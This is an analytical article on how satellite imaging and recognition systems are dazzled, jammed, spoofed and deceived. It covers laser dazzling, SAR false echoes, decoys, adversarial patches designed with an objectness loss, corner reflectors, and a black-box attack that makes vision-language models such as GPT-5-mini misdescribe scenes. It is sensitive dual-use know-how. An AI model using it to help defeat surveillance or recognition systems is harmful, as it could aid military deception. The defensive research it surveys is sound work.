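Each pixel in a camera's sensor turns light into electrons and can hold a limited number. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) simulates a sensor whose pixels hold 25,500 each. Suppose light from a field produces 5,000 electrons in one pixel and stray laser light adds 15,000. Software can subtract the average extra light, but the random variation in the count, which is about the square root of the total, doubles from 71 to 141 electrons, and faint detail disappears. If the laser adds 25,000 instead, the pixel saturates, which means it fills up and registers its maximum value, and no software can recover what the field looked like.

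Dazzling ends when the laser light does, because the pixels empty after each reading. Stronger light can permanently damage the pixels or the filters that cover them. According to Peng and colleagues, silicon sensors typically withstand a million to a billion times the light that saturates them, which in principle leaves a wide margin for dazzling a camera without harming it. But the telescope focuses the laser to a small spot, where the pixels receive far more light than their neighbours, which get only what scatters inside the optics. The same laser can therefore dazzle part of a picture and burn out a few pixels in the middle of that part.

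Infrared cameras, including those on missile-warning satellites, saturate in the same way when a laser shines at a wavelength they detect. Many use materials less robust than silicon.

### Why the effect is local and brief

Butt (2009), in *Effects of Chinese Laser Ranging on Imaging Satellites*, calculated how much of an image a ground-based laser can spoil. A typical high-resolution satellite has a telescope with a field of view of about 1°, which covers 10 km of ground. A single line of pixels in the telescope scans the landscape like the bar of a desktop scanner. The satellite's view moves at about 7 km per second, so the laser stays in view for about 1.5 seconds, but its light falls directly on the line of pixels for only about a ten-thousandth of a second.

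When the laser is in the telescope's view, scattered light can drown out the ground around it, but only within that view. When the laser is outside the view, it adds at most a little background light. On an eight-minute pass the satellite could photograph a strip some 3,400 km long, of which the laser would spoil about 10 km, or 0.3 per cent. A mapping company would barely notice the loss, but an analyst who needs to see the building next to the laser would get nothing useful. A country that wanted to hide many sites this way would need many lasers, and analysts could use the blank patches to decide where to look next. Cloud blocks both the laser and the camera.

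Butt studied satellite laser ranging, which measures an orbit by timing reflected pulses. A ranging laser that fires ten times a second would put about 15 pulses into the telescope while the sensor recorded 15,000 lines, so the picture would hardly change. A pulse could do permanent damage if it arrived just as the line of pixels crossed the laser, but the chance of that was about 1 in 1,000 per pass. A continuous laser is more disruptive because it has no gaps during which the sensor could record clean lines.

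The study followed reports in 2006 that China had fired lasers at American reconnaissance satellites. A US command sergeant major working on missile defence said that the satellites had suddenly become less effective over China and that tracking sensors had detected the beams. The director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites, said the event had not materially damaged the satellite's ability to collect information, and the general in charge of space operations saw no clear sign of deliberate disruption. Butt argued that laser ranging would fit the two senior officials' statements, but the public details were too sparse to settle the question.

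Later evidence is no better. Russia said it had fielded a truck-mounted dazzler called Peresvet in 2019, but Freethink's *Russians reportedly building a satellite-blinding laser. How would it work?*, a reprint of a 2022 article, found no confirmation that it had worked. France and Germany have shown interest in lasers for non-destructive use against satellites, according to the Secure World Foundation. The record is thin partly because only the satellite's operator knows whether an attack succeeded, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Non-Kinetic Physical Attack* points out. The attacker therefore cannot be sure that the laser hid the convoy beside it.

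### What a detector does with a dazzled image

A recognition model normally has no label for "cannot see". Many classifiers calculate a score z for each label and convert the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The probabilities add up to 1 for any input, even an image unlike anything in the training data. If three labels have scores of 6, 1 and 1, the first gets a probability of 98.7 per cent. This means only that its score was well above the others, which can happen as easily with a streak of glare as with a real truck.

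In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers shone a laser into a car camera's lens from just below a stop sign 10 m away. The object detector missed the sign and labelled a building as a train. It found the sign again when the camera used high dynamic range, which merges short and long exposures so that bright areas saturate less.

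That remedy has its own weakness. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) reports tests of pulsed light against a driver-assistance camera that merges exposures. The driving software normally displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when it was blocked, but under the pulsed light it displayed neither. In a separate trial, the part of the image around a pedestrian became about four times as bright.

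Ordinary lens flare has similar effects. In *FlareX* (2025), flare hid bicycles and motorcycles from an object detector and made the detector mistake some bicycles for motorcycles. In *DFDNet* (2025), intense flare made a detector mark patches of background as objects. Both papers illustrate these errors with a few pictures and do not measure how often they happen. *PaniCar* (2025) calls the effect of flare on object detectors "underexplored", and it is even less explored for satellites. A stop sign fills a good part of a car camera's picture, but a vehicle seen from orbit may cover a few dozen pixels, so a small patch of glare could erase it completely.

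### Noise jamming against radar

A SAR satellite sends thousands of radio pulses towards the ground as it flies past. The delay of each echo gives the distance to an object, and the way the echo's phase changes during the pass gives the object's position along the flight path.

The pulse has to travel both ways, and it spreads out on each leg. At range R, a radar with power P and antenna gain G produces a power density of PG/(4πR²) at the target. The target reflects some of this according to its radar cross section σ, an area that expresses how strongly it reflects. Back at the satellite, the echo's power density is

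PGσ / ((4π)²R⁴)

A jammer beside the target transmits in one direction only, so its power density at the satellite is

PⱼGⱼ / (4πR²)

Doubling a radar's distance from both its target and the jammer makes the radar echo 16 times weaker (12 dB), but the jamming signal only 4 times weaker (6 dB). The jammer therefore gains 6 dB on the echo each time the distance doubles, which helps it against radar satellites because they operate far from their targets.

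SAR makes up for much of this disadvantage by combining echoes. Those from the same object add in phase, so their combined power grows with the square of their number, while the power of random noise grows only in proportion to the number. Combining 10,000 echoes therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 10,000, or 40 dB. A noise jammer has to overcome this gain as well as the echo itself.

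*Categorization of Jammers for Spaceborne SAR Systems* (Chiari, Jagdhuber and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations, run at the German Aerospace Center, of how jamming affects the radar image of a simple scene with three bright targets. Even a jammer on a single frequency raised the noise over the whole image, because the processing spreads the jammer's energy out. Increasing the jammer's power a hundredfold (20 dB) raised the noise by the same factor but left the targets as sharp as before. With enough power spread over enough of the radar's band, noise can cover the targets completely, and anyone looking at the image will see that it is unusable.

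### False echoes

The processing that suppresses noise does not suppress signals that resemble the radar's own pulse. In the same simulations, imitation pulses raised the noise level 4.5 dB higher than a noise jammer did, using a hundredth of its power. A device that records the radar's pulse and sends it back produces a signal even closer to a real echo.

| Signal from the ground | Effect on the simulated image |
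|---|---|
| Noise or a single frequency | Higher background noise everywhere |
| Pulses that resemble the radar's | Strong patterned noise that hides targets |
| Repeated copies of the radar's pulse | Blurred false targets, some of them covering real ones |
| Copies with timing, phase and strength fitted to a chosen place | Sharp false targets, or a real target that fades or vanishes |

Simple copies of the radar pulse appear blurred in the image. They have the right shape, so the software can calculate their distance, but their phase is wrong, so it cannot focus them along the flight path. To place a sharp false object in the image, the jammer must change the delay and phase of each copy as the satellite moves, matching the echo of a real object at that spot.

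Removing a real object is harder. The false signal must arrive in opposite phase to the echo so that the two cancel. To remove 99 per cent of the echo's power, it must match the echo's strength and stay within about 6° of exactly opposite phase, which is half a millimetre of path length at a 3 cm wavelength. Cancellation failed when Chiari and colleagues tested a jammer that relies on publicly available orbit data, with an assumed error of 6 km in one direction and 100 m in the other two.

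They call a jammer that adapts fully to the radar a theoretical construct for now, because it would have to calculate everything during the pass. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MFE-STN*, describe the threat as already here, with false targets virtually indistinguishable from real ones. Their dataset is simulated, though, so it doesn't show that anyone has done this to a satellite. The public evidence better supports the first, more cautious view.

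### Interference in real radar images

Capella Space, an American company with a fleet of radar satellites, has seen interference with GPS and with its imaging data. In Via Satellite's *How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat* (2024), its chief executive, Frank Backes, said the interference occurred along Russia's borders with Ukraine and its European neighbours, in the Middle East, and in areas of conflict in the South China Sea. He said Capella could reduce the effect on its images, but the company has an interest in saying so and gave no before-and-after measurements.

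In public images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, such interference appeared as coloured stripes about 250 km long and 5 km wide across Crimea. Social media users accused Russia of jamming the satellite, but two Sentinel-1 managers at the European Space Agency (ESA) said in Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* that they did not consider the interference deliberate. Ground radars legitimately share the satellite's frequency band, and armies use them heavily in wartime. Armada's best guess was that the stripes came from the surveillance radar of a Russian air-defence system.

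The interference also reveals the location of its source, because stripes from northbound and southbound passes cross in an X. The Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond* reports that one researcher used these marks to find American-made Patriot air-defence batteries in several Middle Eastern countries. A military jammer would risk being located in the same way. Bellingcat's *Radar Interference Tracker* lets anyone search for such stripes on a map.

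In January 2026 a GPS jammer near Shiraz in Iran left streaks in images from NISAR, a US-Indian radar satellite whose frequency band is close to one used by GPS. The streaks ran at right angles to the satellite's flight path. GPS World's *Converging on the jammer* explains that the jammer stayed in one place, so the software could focus it along the path as it would a building. But its noise did not match the radar's pulse, so it smeared across the path. In the simulated images with copied pulses, the blur ran along the path instead, so the direction of a smear is a clue to its cause.

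None of these cases shows a false object in an operational image. They show noise, most of it a by-product of something else.

### Recognition models and interfered radar images

Radar recognition models can fail badly when another signal overlaps the target's. *EMWaveNet* (2024) reports tests on a public collection of radar images of ten target types. The tests added the signals of different targets together, phase included, so that the objects overlapped. Standard deep-learning networks could hardly recognise anything. The paper's own network, built around the physics of radio waves, did better, and it also held up better as radar returns from forest covered more of a target.

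These tests used computer-made mixtures, not jammed satellite passes, and they examined errors about a real target. With a good false echo, the model may correctly label the pixels as launcher-like, with high confidence, and the error is to assume that a missile launcher produced them. Li and colleagues address this by placing an extra module in front of an ordinary recognition network to detect the small distortions that imperfect copying leaves behind. For known classes, the module raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of targets found with the share of finds that are right, by 12.19 per cent. More accurate copying would leave smaller distortions to detect.

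### Deceiving satellites that locate transmitters

Satellites can locate a radar or radio by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. If the signal reaches one satellite a microsecond before another, the transmitter is 300 m closer to the first, which places it on a known curve. A third satellite adds another curve, and the curves cross at the transmitter. A single satellite can use the change in the signal's frequency, as Murrian and colleagues did to locate the jammer in Syria.

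A decoy transmitter imitates the signal of a radar or headquarters from a different location. The satellite locates the decoy correctly, but a trained classifier labels it as the equipment it imitates, which leads to the false conclusion that the real equipment is there. Fingerprinting, which identifies individual transmitters by tiny quirks in their signals, may expose the decoy if analysts have earlier recordings of the real transmitter. They will have none for a unit that has just arrived, and Ma and colleagues showed that the classifiers can be misled.

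Ship positions are easier to fake. Most large vessels broadcast their identity, position and course over the automatic identification system, which satellites can receive. The sender can enter a false position, or false GPS signals may cause an honest ship to report the wrong one. A satellite that only decodes the message will plot the ship in the wrong place, but one that also locates the source of the signal can reveal that a tanker reporting a position 300 km out at sea is transmitting from a harbour.

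This check depends on how accurately the satellite can locate a transmitter. If the estimate is accurate only to within 6 km, a false position 3 km away will pass. Software trained on normal shipping patterns will flag a vessel that jumps 300 km in ten minutes, but an invented ship moving steadily at 12 knots looks ordinary. These methods also cannot find a ship that has switched its transmitter off.

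The jammer near Shiraz gives an idea of how large location errors are in practice, because its true position was known from other intelligence. GPS World's study used CYGNSS, eight small NASA satellites that measure GPS signals reflected from the Earth. Averaging the positions of all 785 disturbed measurements put the jammer 32 km from its true location. Fitting the measurements to the expected fall in signal strength with distance reduced the error to 4.3 km. Two NISAR passes gave an error of 6.3 km, partly because both followed the same track and so measured the jammer's signal from nearly the same angle.

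After war broke out on 28 February, the noise near Shiraz rose from about 15 per cent above normal to between 70 and 84 per cent above by mid-March. A stronger jammer, several jammers together, or one that had switched from intermittent to continuous transmission would each explain the rise. An analyst counting enemy equipment could therefore get quite different answers from the same data.

### Detection, filtering and a second sensor

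Interference detectors flag unusual readings, but many of these have natural causes. *Space-Based GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Detection Evaluation Through Multi-Satellite Data Integration* (2026) avoids the standard CYGNSS warning flag because mountains and inland water trigger it falsely. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) sets its alarm threshold using quiet stretches of the Pacific and the Amazon, where rough terrain can raise the noise without a jammer. The resulting detector looks for strong, sustained interference, so a weak or brief burst can stay below the threshold.

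Detecting false echoes requires other tests, because they may add no visible noise. Feng, Xu and Wu (2018), in *Deceptive jamming detection for SAR based on cross-track interferometry*, explain that detectors that look for odd brightness become less effective when the false target is faint or the ground is complicated. Their method instead compares the echo's phase at two antennas. For real ground, the phase difference varies with position because the echoes come from different directions. False echoes all come from the jammer, so their phase difference stays nearly constant wherever they appear in the image. The test needs a second antenna and works poorly if the false object is right beside the jammer, where the direction is almost correct. *Deceptive jamming detection in radar systems* (2026) reports a detection rate of 92.37 per cent for stationary jammers in simulation, but this rate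 does not account for false alarms.

A false echo also lacks a shadow. A real vehicle stops radar pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark patch in the image. A jammer can add a bright false vehicle, but to create the dark patch it would have to cancel real echoes from the ground. The missing shadow may not be visible on surfaces that already appear dark to radar, such as calm water.

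Filtering only partly solves the problem. ESA filters Sentinel-1's data, but its managers told Armada that "spurious events remain visible". *Active Blanket Jamming Suppression Method for Spaceborne SAR Images* warns that existing ways of cleaning up a finished image tend to distort it and lose texture. A recognition model may need that texture to tell a tank from a truck. The paper's method first finds the spoiled regions and then treats them separately.

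A coloured filter protects a camera only against lasers at the wavelengths it blocks, and it also removes some of the scene's light. ESA's *Spacecraft Jamming* (2022) says preventive controls cannot easily mitigate optical attacks. Peng and colleagues propose a thin optical element that spreads the laser light before it reaches the sensor, followed by a neural network that restores the picture. In their simulations, this system coped with laser light up to a million times the saturation level. But the network also fills in saturated areas with plausible guesses based on its training images, so the restored picture might show grass where a launcher stood. It would be safer to mark those pixels as unknown for both the recognition model and the analyst, so that neither treats a saturated area as empty ground.

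The most useful check on an image is a second type of sensor, because a laser does not affect radar and a false radar echo does not appear in a photograph. Commercial supply also helps. Gregory Falco, a space-security researcher at Cornell University, told Via Satellite that blocking one provider achieves little when a customer can buy the picture from another. However, radar and optical images are rarely taken at the same time. If a photograph follows a radar image by three hours, a truck driving at 40 km/h could be 120 km away, so its absence would not prove the echo false. Matching images can also mislead, because a metal dummy reflects both sunlight and radar pulses.

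## Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns against image recognition

An adversary can also change what is in front of the sensor instead of interfering with the sensor itself. The sensor accurately records a tank under a net, an inflatable rocket launcher or a printed pattern on a car roof, and the error arises only when a model or an analyst interprets the image.

### How a detector finds a car from above

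An object detector locates and classifies each object in an image. YOLOv3, an older detector that researchers still use in tests, lays three grids of different fineness over the image and proposes three boxes for every cell, which makes about 4,000 boxes for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each box gets an objectness score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain any object, and further scores for the type of object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. If several remaining boxes overlap on one car, it keeps the one with the highest score.

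An attacker can therefore hide a car by lowering its objectness from 0.91 to 0.29, without making the model mistake it for something else. The car then drops out of the output, so an analyst who reviews only the bounding boxes will never see it.

### How a pattern lowers the score

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a detector err when the pattern appears in an image. An attacker designs the patch by adjusting the pattern while keeping the model fixed, which is the reverse of training, where engineers adjust the model using fixed images.

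Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed a patch to hide cars from a YOLOv3 car detector. They began with random colours and used software to paste the patch onto the cars in several hundred photographs, slightly varying its size, angle, brightness and contrast each time so that it would not depend on one exact view. The software then calculated how changing each colour would affect the highest objectness score in the image, adjusted the colours to lower that score, and repeated the process many times.

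A pattern designed this way may be impossible to print or too fine for a distant camera to see. The quantity that the software minimises therefore includes two penalties:

L(P) = highest objectness + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

Here P is the patch, and δ and γ set how much each penalty counts. NPS, the non-printability score, measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce, and adds up these distances. TV, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

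TV(P) = Σ √((p(u,v) − p(u+1,v))² + (p(u,v) − p(u,v+1))²)

A plain grey patch has a total variation of zero, while a fine black-and-white chequerboard has a very high one. From far enough away, a camera can't resolve the chequerboard's squares and records both patches as grey.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured the effect of the smoothness penalty by pasting patches into images digitally. The patch lowered objectness by 33 per cent without the penalty, 81 per cent with a moderate penalty, and 47 per cent with a very strong one, which made the patch almost a single colour. Smoothness helped even without printing, probably because the software shrinks the patch to fit the car, which removes fine detail.

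### Two field tests with opposite results

Du and colleagues printed their patches and photographed them at two sites in Australia, a street seen from a tenth-floor balcony 40 m up and a car park seen from a drone at 60 m. They tried a 1.19 by 0.84 m sheet on the car's roof and, in the street, three 3.2 m strips on the ground around it. The strips are more convenient because a driver can park between them.

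On the street, the roof patch cut the cars' average objectness by 66 to 80 per cent. The strips cut it by 57 per cent for a grey car but only 25 per cent for a white one. In the car park, the roof patch cut average objectness by 79 per cent for a blue car, 49 per cent for the grey one and 25 per cent for the white one.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called their own patches "entirely ineffective" in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, fixed patches to a Jeep's roof or laid them along its route through the Californian desert. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). The team ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

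| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the camera | 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3, trained on overhead images of cars | Faster R-CNN, four versions with different training |
| Images used to design the patch | Photographs of the same street and car park | Public and RAND image collections from other places |
| Size of the roof patch | 1.19 × 0.84 m | 1.22 × 1.22 m |
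| Varied the patch's size during design | Yes | For one patch only |
| Aim of the patch | Lower the objectness score | Increase the detector's errors of all kinds |
| Measure of success | Fall in the average score | Visible false detections, or a missed Jeep |

The physical results in Woo and Lee's paper, which describes printed patches, three cars and the same two kinds of site, come from Du and colleagues' 2021 experiment and are not a third field test. Woo and Lee's table credits Du and colleagues, and its values and numbers of video frames are identical. Their own contribution is the digital tests, in which strips around the car did best, reducing objectness by 85.51 per cent compared with 72.59 per cent for the roof patch. In the 2021 experiment, the roof patch did better outdoors. Woo and Lee plausibly suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the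 ground depend on a precise arrangement that a slightly different viewpoint or a small placement error can spoil.

### Why the results differ

Height explains part of the disagreement. With the same camera and lens, a patch takes up a quarter as much of the image from 120 m as from 60 m. RAND's policy report on the desert experiment, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, supports this explanation. At about 100 feet (30 m), the patches made the detectors treat the Jeep as two separate objects, but this effect stopped above that height. "Entirely ineffective" is therefore slightly too strong. But the Australian patches worked at 40 and 60 m, so height cannot be the whole explanation.

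How the two teams prepared their patches for a change of scale probably matters more. Hartnett and colleagues designed one set on satellite images with 30 cm pixels, where a patch of 160 by 160 pixels covers 48 m of ground on each side. They then printed it about 1.2 m wide, some 40 times smaller. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed its effect. Du and colleagues instead matched the patch in their design images to the size of the printed sheet. They also designed and tested it in the same place, whereas the RAND team tested in a desert that looked different from most of the images it had used.

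Access to the model explains little of the difference between the two teams' results, because both had complete knowledge of the detectors they attacked. Other tests suggest that keeping a model secret gives limited protection. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple model that classified 73 per cent of small everyday photographs correctly. A white-box attack on every pixel, made with full knowledge of the model, reduced this to 8 per cent. A black-box attack, made without that knowledge, reduced it to 18 per cent. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports similar figures for patches that hide aircraft from several detectors. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell by up to 87.86 per cent in white-box tests and 85.48 per cent in black-box ones. These are digital results, and the team's physical tests used scaled-down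 scenes.

The Australian patch was meant to hide a car from the detector, while the RAND patch mainly created false objects inside its own outline and suppressed detections elsewhere in the image. Even if the RAND patch had worked on the Jeep's roof, it might have replaced one detection with several. Hartnett and colleagues put it there for convenience, so that the drone could film it against many backgrounds.

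A car can still be detected after its score falls. A white car that scores 0.9 and loses 25 per cent still scores 0.67, well above the threshold. The Australian field test also does not show how much of the fall came from the pattern's design, because the team never photographed a random pattern on a roof for comparison. In the digital tests, random patterns alone lowered objectness by 22 to 51 per cent, partly because they covered the cars.

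The choice of measure can change which patch looks best. Woo and Lee also calculated mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it draws false or badly placed boxes. Without a patch, the detector scored 56.22 per cent. The strips lowered this to 7.46 per cent and the roof patch to 5.98 per cent, making the roof patch slightly stronger on this measure. Patches designed with simulated rain, fog and snow looked weaker when judged by objectness but lowered mAP further, to as little as 4.10 per cent. Woo and Lee conclude that training for weather does not help the attacker, but their mAP figures on clear images suggest that it does.

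The experiments suggest that a patch can work when its designer knows the detector, the location and the camera's height. The RAND result better indicates what happens when those conditions change, although it is based on one Jeep, one attack method and models that each took at most eight hours to train.

### What is left of a patch at 30 cm per pixel

Both field tests used aerial cameras, not satellites. Du and colleagues say their results show a "palpable threat" to the processing of satellite imagery, but they did not test the patches from anywhere near orbital distance.

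At 30 cm per pixel, which is sharp for a commercial satellite image, a patch of 1.19 by 0.84 m measures 4.0 by 2.8 pixels, or about 11 in all. The digital design has 200 by 160 pixels, or 32,000. Each satellite pixel therefore averages the colours of some 2,900 design pixels, and almost all of the pattern is lost. To show the whole design at that resolution, the patch would have to be 60 by 48 m.

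This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's difficulty, because a patch can work even when the image doesn't capture every detail of its design. The detector in the Australian test was trained on images with 15 cm pixels, in which the same sheet would fill about 44 pixels. But the sheet would still fill only a quarter as many pixels in the satellite image, and haze and blur from the telescope would mix the patch's colours with those of the car.

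Zhang and colleagues conclude that an adversary would need patches at least as large as football fields, too large for moving vehicles. They add that a patch on a moving vehicle would have to work in nearly every frame of a video. If it succeeds in 99 per cent of frames and the camera takes 30 a second, the detector still finds the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to follow it. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, although a pattern that fools the model in one frame is likely to fool it in the next. It also doesn't apply to a satellite that takes one picture per pass, where a patch with the same success rate would fail about once in 100 passes.

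The size argument is weaker for aircraft, ships in port and missile sites. A large bomber with a 50 m wingspan is about 167 pixels wide at 30 cm per pixel, and an air force could paint a big pattern on the concrete beside it. For this reason, Lian and colleagues designed some of their patches to lie next to the aircraft. But such a pattern stays in view. Once the other side notices it, engineers can add images of it to the training data, and the owner must then repaint the airfield.

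RAND's report also recommends that defenders enlarge or shrink each image and run the detector at several sizes. A small change of scale can ruin a patch, so a pattern that hides an aircraft at one size may fail at another, and an analyst would know to check the image when the results differ. This takes more computing time, and a patch designed to work over a range of sizes would be harder to detect.

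Both RAND publications argue that a patch is worth using only if it works better than a net or tarpaulin, which requires no knowledge of the model, but neither tests whether it does. A net also hides a vehicle from people, while a bright printed patch may attract their attention. The patch has an advantage only where software selects which images people see.

### Decoys, paint and the tyres on Russian bombers

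RAND's experiments covered hiding real objects but not decoys, which imitate objects that aren't there. A good decoy rocket launcher has the shape, size and colour of a real one. A model that labels it as a rocket launcher is doing what it was trained to do, so the decoy does not exploit a flaw in the model.

A more accurate model is therefore of limited help. In the earlier missile-launcher example, the model produced nine real finds and about 100 false alarms. If the adversary adds 50 decoys and the model mistakes 90 per cent of them for launchers, it produces 45 more alerts, and only about one alert in 17 is real. If engineers then improve the model so that it gives just ten ordinary false alarms, 45 of the remaining 64 alerts are still decoys.

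Ukraine has used this method against human observers. In August 2022 the *Washington Post*, citing Ukrainian officials, reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed on their positions. The Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable tanks and launchers, which it priced in 2023 at about $10,000 to $100,000 each, far less than the weapons they imitate.

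A decoy meant to fool satellites has to match more than the outline of the real equipment. Plain fabric reflects little radar, so an inflatable needs a metallic coating or reflectors to look right to SAR, and a heater if the satellite also has an infrared camera. It should also leave tracks in the mud. It should move now and then, because an analyst who compares a month of images may notice that a "launcher" has never left its field, which a detector working from a single image cannot do.

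Painted decoys are cheaper than three-dimensional ones but easier to detect. Britain's defence ministry reported in April 2024 that Russia had painted silhouettes of ships on quays, probably to confuse drone operators. A painted ship casts no shadow and returns no ship-like radar echo. It might still fool a model that uses only shapes seen from above, or a hurried operator with a poor video link.

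The best-known case that may involve machine vision is Russia's use of car tyres on its bombers. In 2023 commercial satellite images showed tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Tu-95s at Engels air base. That September a NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones, but that NATO did not know whether they would have any effect. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as an example of how to confuse AI, saying that many computer vision models have trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

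Russia may instead have put tyres on its aircraft to confuse missiles. Some cruise missiles carry an infrared camera and, as they near the target, compare its view with a stored picture. Tyres break up the aircraft's outline and change its pattern of warm and cool areas, which could spoil the match. The news site The War Zone interpreted Moore's remark this way.

An attempt to confuse missiles that match images explains the tyres better than an attempt to fool satellites. Engels was a known bomber base, and people recognised the aircraft in the same images that revealed the tyres. Hiding the aircraft from a satellite's detection software would therefore have gained Russia little, whereas making a missile miss would have saved a bomber. The tyres do change how a wing looks in a satellite image, since a car tyre is about 65 cm across, or two pixels at 30 cm per pixel. The two explanations also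 overlap, because a missile that matches images uses a form of machine vision. Moore gave no detection rates, and Russia has not explained the tyres, so how well they work against missiles or satellite detection software remains unknown.

### Snow, new terrain and unfamiliar angles

Models also fail when nobody is trying to deceive them. Distribution shift, which more than doubled the attitude error of Sharma and D'Amico's spacecraft network, also affects images of the ground. Snow, for example, hides a vehicle's edges, changes the colour of its surroundings and covers the tracks it left.

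The clearest military figures come from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Maven system. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent.

An unfamiliar viewing angle can cause similar errors. In December 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force model trained to find a single missile viewed from an oblique angle. On images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the model's confidence had nevertheless been about 90 per cent.

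Both figures are old for such a fast-changing field. Current models are probably better, but it is hard to tell by how much without error rates from the Iran war.

The patch experiments provide some newer and more controlled evidence that detectors can perform worse without any effort by an adversary. When Woo and Lee added simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light and season to images without a patch, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 56.22 to 34.15 per cent. In the desert, the RAND detector trained on satellite images often mistook the Jeep for a building. A version trained only on ordinary photographs scored 0.00 on overhead images of cars. These were not military models, and simulated weather is cruder than real weather.

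An adversary can exploit such failures without knowing anything about the model. It can move vehicles during snowfall, park them on unusual ground or repaint them a colour unlikely to appear in the training images. The effect is less predictable than that of a well-designed patch, but it costs little and does not depend on a particular detector. The model's operators can collect images of the new conditions and retrain it, but this takes time at the start of a war, when the conditions are newest, and even a short delay matters if the target is a mobile missile.

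### Reflectors against radar recognition

Radar can't see a printed pattern, so attacks on SAR recognition use metal. A corner reflector is three metal plates set at right angles, which send a radar pulse back the way it came and make a bright spot in the image. The reflector needs no transmitter, unlike a jammer that produces false echoes.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, report that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on radar recognition. They simulated reflectors around military vehicles. Without reflectors, the recognition model was right on 99.6 per cent of a standard set of radar images. Software then chose the positions and angles of four reflectors, one facing each quarter of the compass, so that at least one would be visible from any side.

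| Reflectors in the simulation | Share of correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Four, random positions | 7.4% |
| Three, chosen positions | 40.7% |
| Four, chosen positions | 69.1% |
| Eight, chosen positions | 82.2% |
| One, with the radar's exact direction known | 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent shows that most of the errors came from the positions of the bright spots, which exploited a weakness in the model, rather than from the bright spots alone. The last row is the most relevant to satellites, because their predictable orbits reveal the direction from which a radar will look. But the effect weakens quickly when that direction is uncertain. A single reflector succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time when the direction could be off by up to 45°.

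The simulated radar was also 4.5 to 5 km away and moving at 50 m per second, much more like a radar on an aircraft than one on a satellite. The simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector. It also assumed that soldiers could place each reflector precisely. If the vehicle shifted relative to the reflectors, soldiers would have to realign them.

In their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical. They added a simulated reflector about 30 cm wide to the middle of each vehicle, and the detector's mAP fell from 57 to 32 per cent. After they retrained the model on images with such reflectors, it recovered to 56 per cent. They also note that a bright spot can prompt a closer look, perhaps with an optical camera. These are good reasons to doubt that reflectors can hide a vehicle for long. But the model was retrained on reflectors in one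 known position, and an adversary could keep moving them. The adversary might also be satisfied if the other side saw a vehicle but misidentified it, which is the error Lemeire and colleagues measured.

A model's resistance to these attacks can be misleading. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), some radar models appear robust because they rely too heavily on the background instead of the target's own echoes. Such a model would be harder to fool by altering the target's echoes, but it might do well in tests where each type of vehicle always stands on the same sort of ground, then fail when the vehicle moves elsewhere.

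The usual defence, as for radio classifiers, is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on altered inputs. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this as particularly effective but notes that it often requires a larger network, which needs more computing for every image. A data centre on the ground can provide this more easily than a satellite with limited power.

### Models that describe satellite images in words

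Vision-language models take an image and a question as input and produce a text answer. An analyst can ask one to describe a scene instead of training a separate detector for each type of object. These models can handle far more varied scenes than YOLOv3, but small changes to the pixels can mislead them too.

In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models describe one overhead scene as if it were another. Without access to the target models, they used five public image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, and altered the first image until its numbers resembled those of the second. No pixel value changed by more than about 6 per cent of the full range. They then gave the altered image to each target model and asked for a one-sentence description.

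The attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in 50 per cent of cases with scenes from one image collection and 71 per cent with scenes from another. The best of the earlier methods tested reached only 30 and 39 per cent. The attack succeeded in 71 to 75 per cent of cases against GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for satellite and aerial images, so specialist training on such images gave no obvious protection.

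The images showed types of land cover and were only 224 pixels wide, so these percentages do not measure missed tanks or false detections of missile launchers. Another language model compared the description of each altered image with that of the intended scene, and any similarity score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

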